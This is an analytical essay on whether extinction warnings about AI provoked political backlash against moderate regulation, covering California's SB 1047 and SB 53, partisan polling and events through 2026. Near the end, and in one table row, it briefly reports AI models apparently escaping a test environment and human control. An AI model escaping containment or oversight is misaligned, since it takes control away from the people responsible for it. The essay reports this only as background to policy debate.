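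People explained the failure in very different ways, and few blamed talk of extinction. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kohler and Klaus (2024) set out the arguments on both sides and added their own analysis.

| Whose account | What was wrong with the bill, or why it failed | Part played by talk of extinction |
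|---|---|---|
| Opponents, as Kohler and Klaus describe them | It would hurt competitiveness and open-source developers, intrude on federal powers and neglect present harms | The bill rested on "alarmist fantasies" |
| Newsom's veto message | It singled out the largest models, ignored how people used them and lacked an empirical basis | Not mentioned |
| Kohler and Klaus | Perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language in the first draft made it a lightning rod | Not mentioned |
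| Supporters of the bill | Technology investors had more influence over Newsom | Not blamed |
| Nate Soares | Politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a young industry | There was too little of it |

Opponents did use the charge of alarmism, so the second step of the argument happened here too. But they also made other complaints, which they could have made even if nobody had predicted the end of the world. Some of these contradict the charge of alarmism. An opponent who complains that a bill neglects disinformation and job losses is, at least in theory, asking for more regulation of AI.

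In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". He did not distance himself from people who fear catastrophe. His main objection was that the bill would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered.

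Backlash could still have influenced Newsom less obviously. He twice asked for rules based on evidence, and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". He may have been politely calling the bill speculative, or he may simply have wanted better evidence.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill may not have been his real ones. Its supporters were baffled by his objection that it left out small models, because nobody on either side had wanted to regulate them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder successor that required disclosure. Amodei notes that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Newsom evidently had little objection to leaving smaller developers alone.

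Supporters instead blamed lobbying, pointing to Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described Conway as a long-time ally who might persuade Newsom to reject SB 53 too. It quoted Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying of Newsom, "He needs money from the tech industry."

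Campaigners who have just lost would naturally rather blame donors than their own message, but public opinion doesn't explain the veto. Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

### Whether the bill was modest, and where it came from

The backlash argument is about modest bills, but not everyone thought SB 1047 was modest. Dean Ball, who opposed it, called it "a sweeping bill" in *What Comes After SB 1047?*. He listed developer liability, identity checks on data-centre customers, a new auditing industry, whistleblower protections and a publicly owned computing cluster, and said the public had seriously debated only the first. Someone who sincerely saw the bill this way would have opposed it even without hardline rhetoric.

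Supporters of the bill answered with evidence from share prices. Before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill about a 33 per cent chance of becoming law. If investors had expected the law to cut the value of AI companies by 6 per cent, the veto should have raised their shares by about a third of that, or 2 per cent. Four leading AI stocks rose by about 0.5 per cent, the same as the Nasdaq index. This suggests investors did not expect a disaster, but it can't rule out a smaller cost, because shares like these often move by a percentage point in a day for no clear reason.

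The origins of SB 1047 fit the backlash argument less well. Wiener got the idea in 2023 at gatherings in San Francisco where young researchers and activists discussed the future of AI. One of the bill's three co-sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement that May. People who feared extinction therefore did much to create the bill. Had nobody warned of extinction in 2023, opponents would have had one less argument, but there might have been no bill to oppose. This supports extinction warnings but not the maximalist message, because the Center for AI Safety was not asking for a halt.

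The fight may also have pushed some moderates towards a harder line. After the veto, several supporters warned the industry that it had turned down the mildest deal it would ever get. Some talked of allying with unions and critics of technology companies to write a much broader bill. An observer could easily think these tougher demands came before the bill's defeat rather than after it.

### The charge that the modest bill did the damage

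Soares thinks that SB 1047 failed because it was too timid and that it harmed the wider debate. His evidence includes remarks by two Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Neither complained about people predicting catastrophe. Soares concluded that they saw the bill as an attempt to regulate a normal industry, which is how it was written.

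In the discussion below his essay for MIRI, he went further and called the bill "a force holding the Overton window together". He argued that asking for little more than annual safety reports implied that such reports would nearly solve the problem and that serious people don't talk about AI killing everyone. He suggested that the bill may have turned Cruz and Vance against AI regulation and hardened the opposition of Newsom and Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco.

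This is the backlash argument with the roles reversed, and it has the same weakness, since Cruz and Vance might have held the same views without the bill. Soares presents the claim about the Overton window as a suspicion and offers no direct evidence for it.

A critic in the same discussion asked who would have supported a stronger bill. Presumably the companies and investors who had lobbied against the weaker bill would not have, and they would have found a stronger one easier to attack. Soares replied that he had no firm view on whether the bill he wanted would have passed.

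SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, replaced most of the liability with disclosure, and Newsom, who had vetoed the earlier bill, signed it. This gives some support to the bill author who told Soares that SB 1047 had been slightly too controversial. But AI had become more capable by then, and Transformer also mentioned Newsom's possible run for president in 2028, which gave him a reason to look tough on technology companies. SB 53 became law in the same year that Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so hardline messages had not made a modest AI law impossible in California.

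### Have the parties split?

Amodei's claim that AI became polarised is easier to test than his explanation for it. If Republicans had reacted against hardline warnings, their views on AI risk and safety rules should have moved away from those of Democrats.

Republicans and Democrats differed little at the start. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, they were about equally concerned that AI would end the human race. Another poll that month found no party difference on a pause, but more support among Democrats for an agency modelled on the FDA. That gap probably reflects ordinary party views on federal agencies, so later gaps on regulation have to be compared with it rather than with zero.

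| Question | When | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 2025 | 79% | 88% |
| Require an off switch for the most powerful systems | June 2026 | 83% | 88% |
| Require a formal review of AI models | June 2026 | 64% | 76% |
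| Control exports of AI software and hardware | June 2026 | 72% | 61% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 54% | 36% |
| American leadership in AI is very or extremely important | June 2026 | 54% | 34% |

The first two rows come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Republicans were 13 points more concerned than Democrats in 2023, and two years later the parties were level. A backlash could explain the nine-point fall in concern among Republicans, but so could the arrival in office of a Republican president who favoured the industry. Republicans' greater trust in the government to regulate AI well suggests that many people were thinking about who was in charge.

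Large majorities in both parties agree on safety rules. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports support for keeping them even if that slows development. AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found gaps of only two to six points between the parties on its main safety questions. The gap over an off switch was five points, with a margin of error of about five points if about 350 voters identified with each party.

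The institute calls partisan differences in the poll "negligible" and says the widest was 11 points, on export controls. But the Star-Telegram reported a 12-point gap in the same poll on whether AI models should go through a formal review. Such a review is much closer to what moderates want than an off switch is, and nearly two-thirds of Republicans supported it.

The parties disagree more about working with other countries. Pew Research Center found that Republicans care much more than Democrats about American leadership in AI. According to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted America to act alone. This disagreement is a bigger obstacle to a worldwide halt, which would need a treaty, than to domestic testing.

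Few voters seem to see AI as a party issue. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various problems better than President Trump, 22 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans answered "about the same" on AI regulation. On immigration, 7 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans gave that answer.

However, opinion has polarised somewhat. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats had since become much more hostile and Republicans more favourable. YouGov's finding that only liberals have become more worried about extinction also suggests polarisation.

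The timing of the partisan split over AI companies counts against Amodei's explanation. He says the hardliners were loudest in 2023 and 2024, but the parties still agreed about the companies in 2024 and divided after the change of president. The backlash might have been slow to develop, but the explanation is very hard to test if the delay could be any length.

### An experiment on political messages about AI

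*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether political messages about AI divide people. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Each person read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and offered a choice of three petitions, one matching each statement.

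In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People changed their views most when a statement contradicted what they already believed, so the messages tended to reduce differences of opinion. Among those willing to sign a petition, readers of the optimistic and balanced statements were more likely than the control group to choose the balanced petition. The effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and right.

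Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign a petition by about three points, but the pessimistic statement, the only one that resembles a warning, had no significant effect.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that gloomy talk about AI automatically polarises voters. But the statements were about jobs, and the pessimistic one promised to protect workers, not to stop AI. The politician also had no party, so participants could not learn which side their own leaders were on, which is usually what polarises voters. When the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

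A legislature can be gridlocked even when voters agree. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 per cent of voters, and 20 per cent of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Republican leaders in Congress had tried to do so anyway. If there was a backlash, it was mostly among politicians and lobbyists.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The theory that hardliners hurt moderates and the theory that they helped lead to different expectations about each major event since 2023.

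| Event | Expected if hardliners hurt | Expected if they helped | Explanation that needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023: US executive order and UK summit | Officials avoid the subject | Officials act | ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI urgent for every government |
| 2024: veto of SB 1047 | Veto | Signature | Investors lobbied a governor who needed them |
| 2025: Congress considers overriding state AI laws | Override passes | Override fails | A new administration wanted it; a Republican senator blocked it to protect children and musicians |
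| 2025: California's disclosure law | No law | A law | The bill was weaker, and AI more capable |
| 2026: federal safety proposals beside a bill to ban superintelligence | Proposals shrink or lose sponsors | Proposals grow stronger | AI agents had escaped human control; an election was coming |
| September 2026: Coxon's warning | Politicians mock or ignore it | Politicians respond | Voters had already turned against data centres |

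Governments acted within months of the 2023 op-ed, although the White House had said that March that it was already working on the subject. Their quick action seems to count against the backlash theory, but Amodei dates the change in mood to 2025, so early action followed by later resistance also fits his account.

The clearest setback for moderates came with the change of administration in January 2025. The new government favoured deregulation and national competitiveness, and reversed earlier federal oversight. The election is a simpler explanation for this than a backlash against hardliners. Battiston and colleagues found that AI hardly featured in American or European party platforms, so it is unlikely that many voters chose a president in reaction to Yudkowsky. Hardliners might still have influenced the few advisers who wrote the new policy, though Amodei offers no evidence that they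 did.

The fight over state laws suggests that neither theory matters much. Cruz tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI laws to that year's main budget bill. The ban would have prevented California from having its disclosure law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, stopped him, according to the news story *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). She said the ban would leave Tennessee's "creators and precious children" unprotected, and did not give extinction as a reason.

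By 2026 the federal debate had moved towards regulation again. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily for a security review. By December members of Congress had made three major proposals to let the government evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. None of these proposals had become law.

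The ban had not scared lawmakers away from the milder proposals, which were at least as strict as the licensing ideas of 2023, but it is less clear that it helped those proposals. That May, the same news story gave two reasons for the lack of progress, neither related to how campaigners talked about extinction. Democrats thought the safeguards on offer were weaker than existing state laws, and many preferred to wait and see whether they would win the November elections.

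### The warning that a hundred million people saw

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Nick Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, backed him publicly and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

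Politicians in both American parties responded within about two days. Cruz, who a year earlier had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

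Cruz's response is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view, eight months earlier, that talking about AI risk had become politically unpopular. If alarming language had permanently turned Republicans against the subject, Cruz should have been among the last to respond this way. In January 2025 he had asked Elon Musk on his podcast about killer robots annihilating humanity, and Soares thought he sounded rather dismissive. But calling something "scary as hell" doesn't show how he would vote. Two days is also too short for opponents to organise, so the reaction can't show whether a backlash came later.

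Other safety-minded employees had left leading AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon did, which makes the response to Coxon more informative. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a post that Lichtenberg calls nearly identical to Coxon's, and it had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warned that the world was in peril and reached about a million people in two days. Coxon's audience was at least 16 times Leike's.

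Part of the difference may be luck. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so a post that happens to spread early can reach far more people than another just like it. True and false warnings can both spread this way.

Events had also changed the audience for AI risk messaging. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support ways of pacing development. Polls had shown majorities against data centres since about March, largely because people feared higher electricity bills. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centres that summer. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75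 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Americans were already imposing some of the toughest limits the industry had faced, most of them because of concerns about electricity and land.
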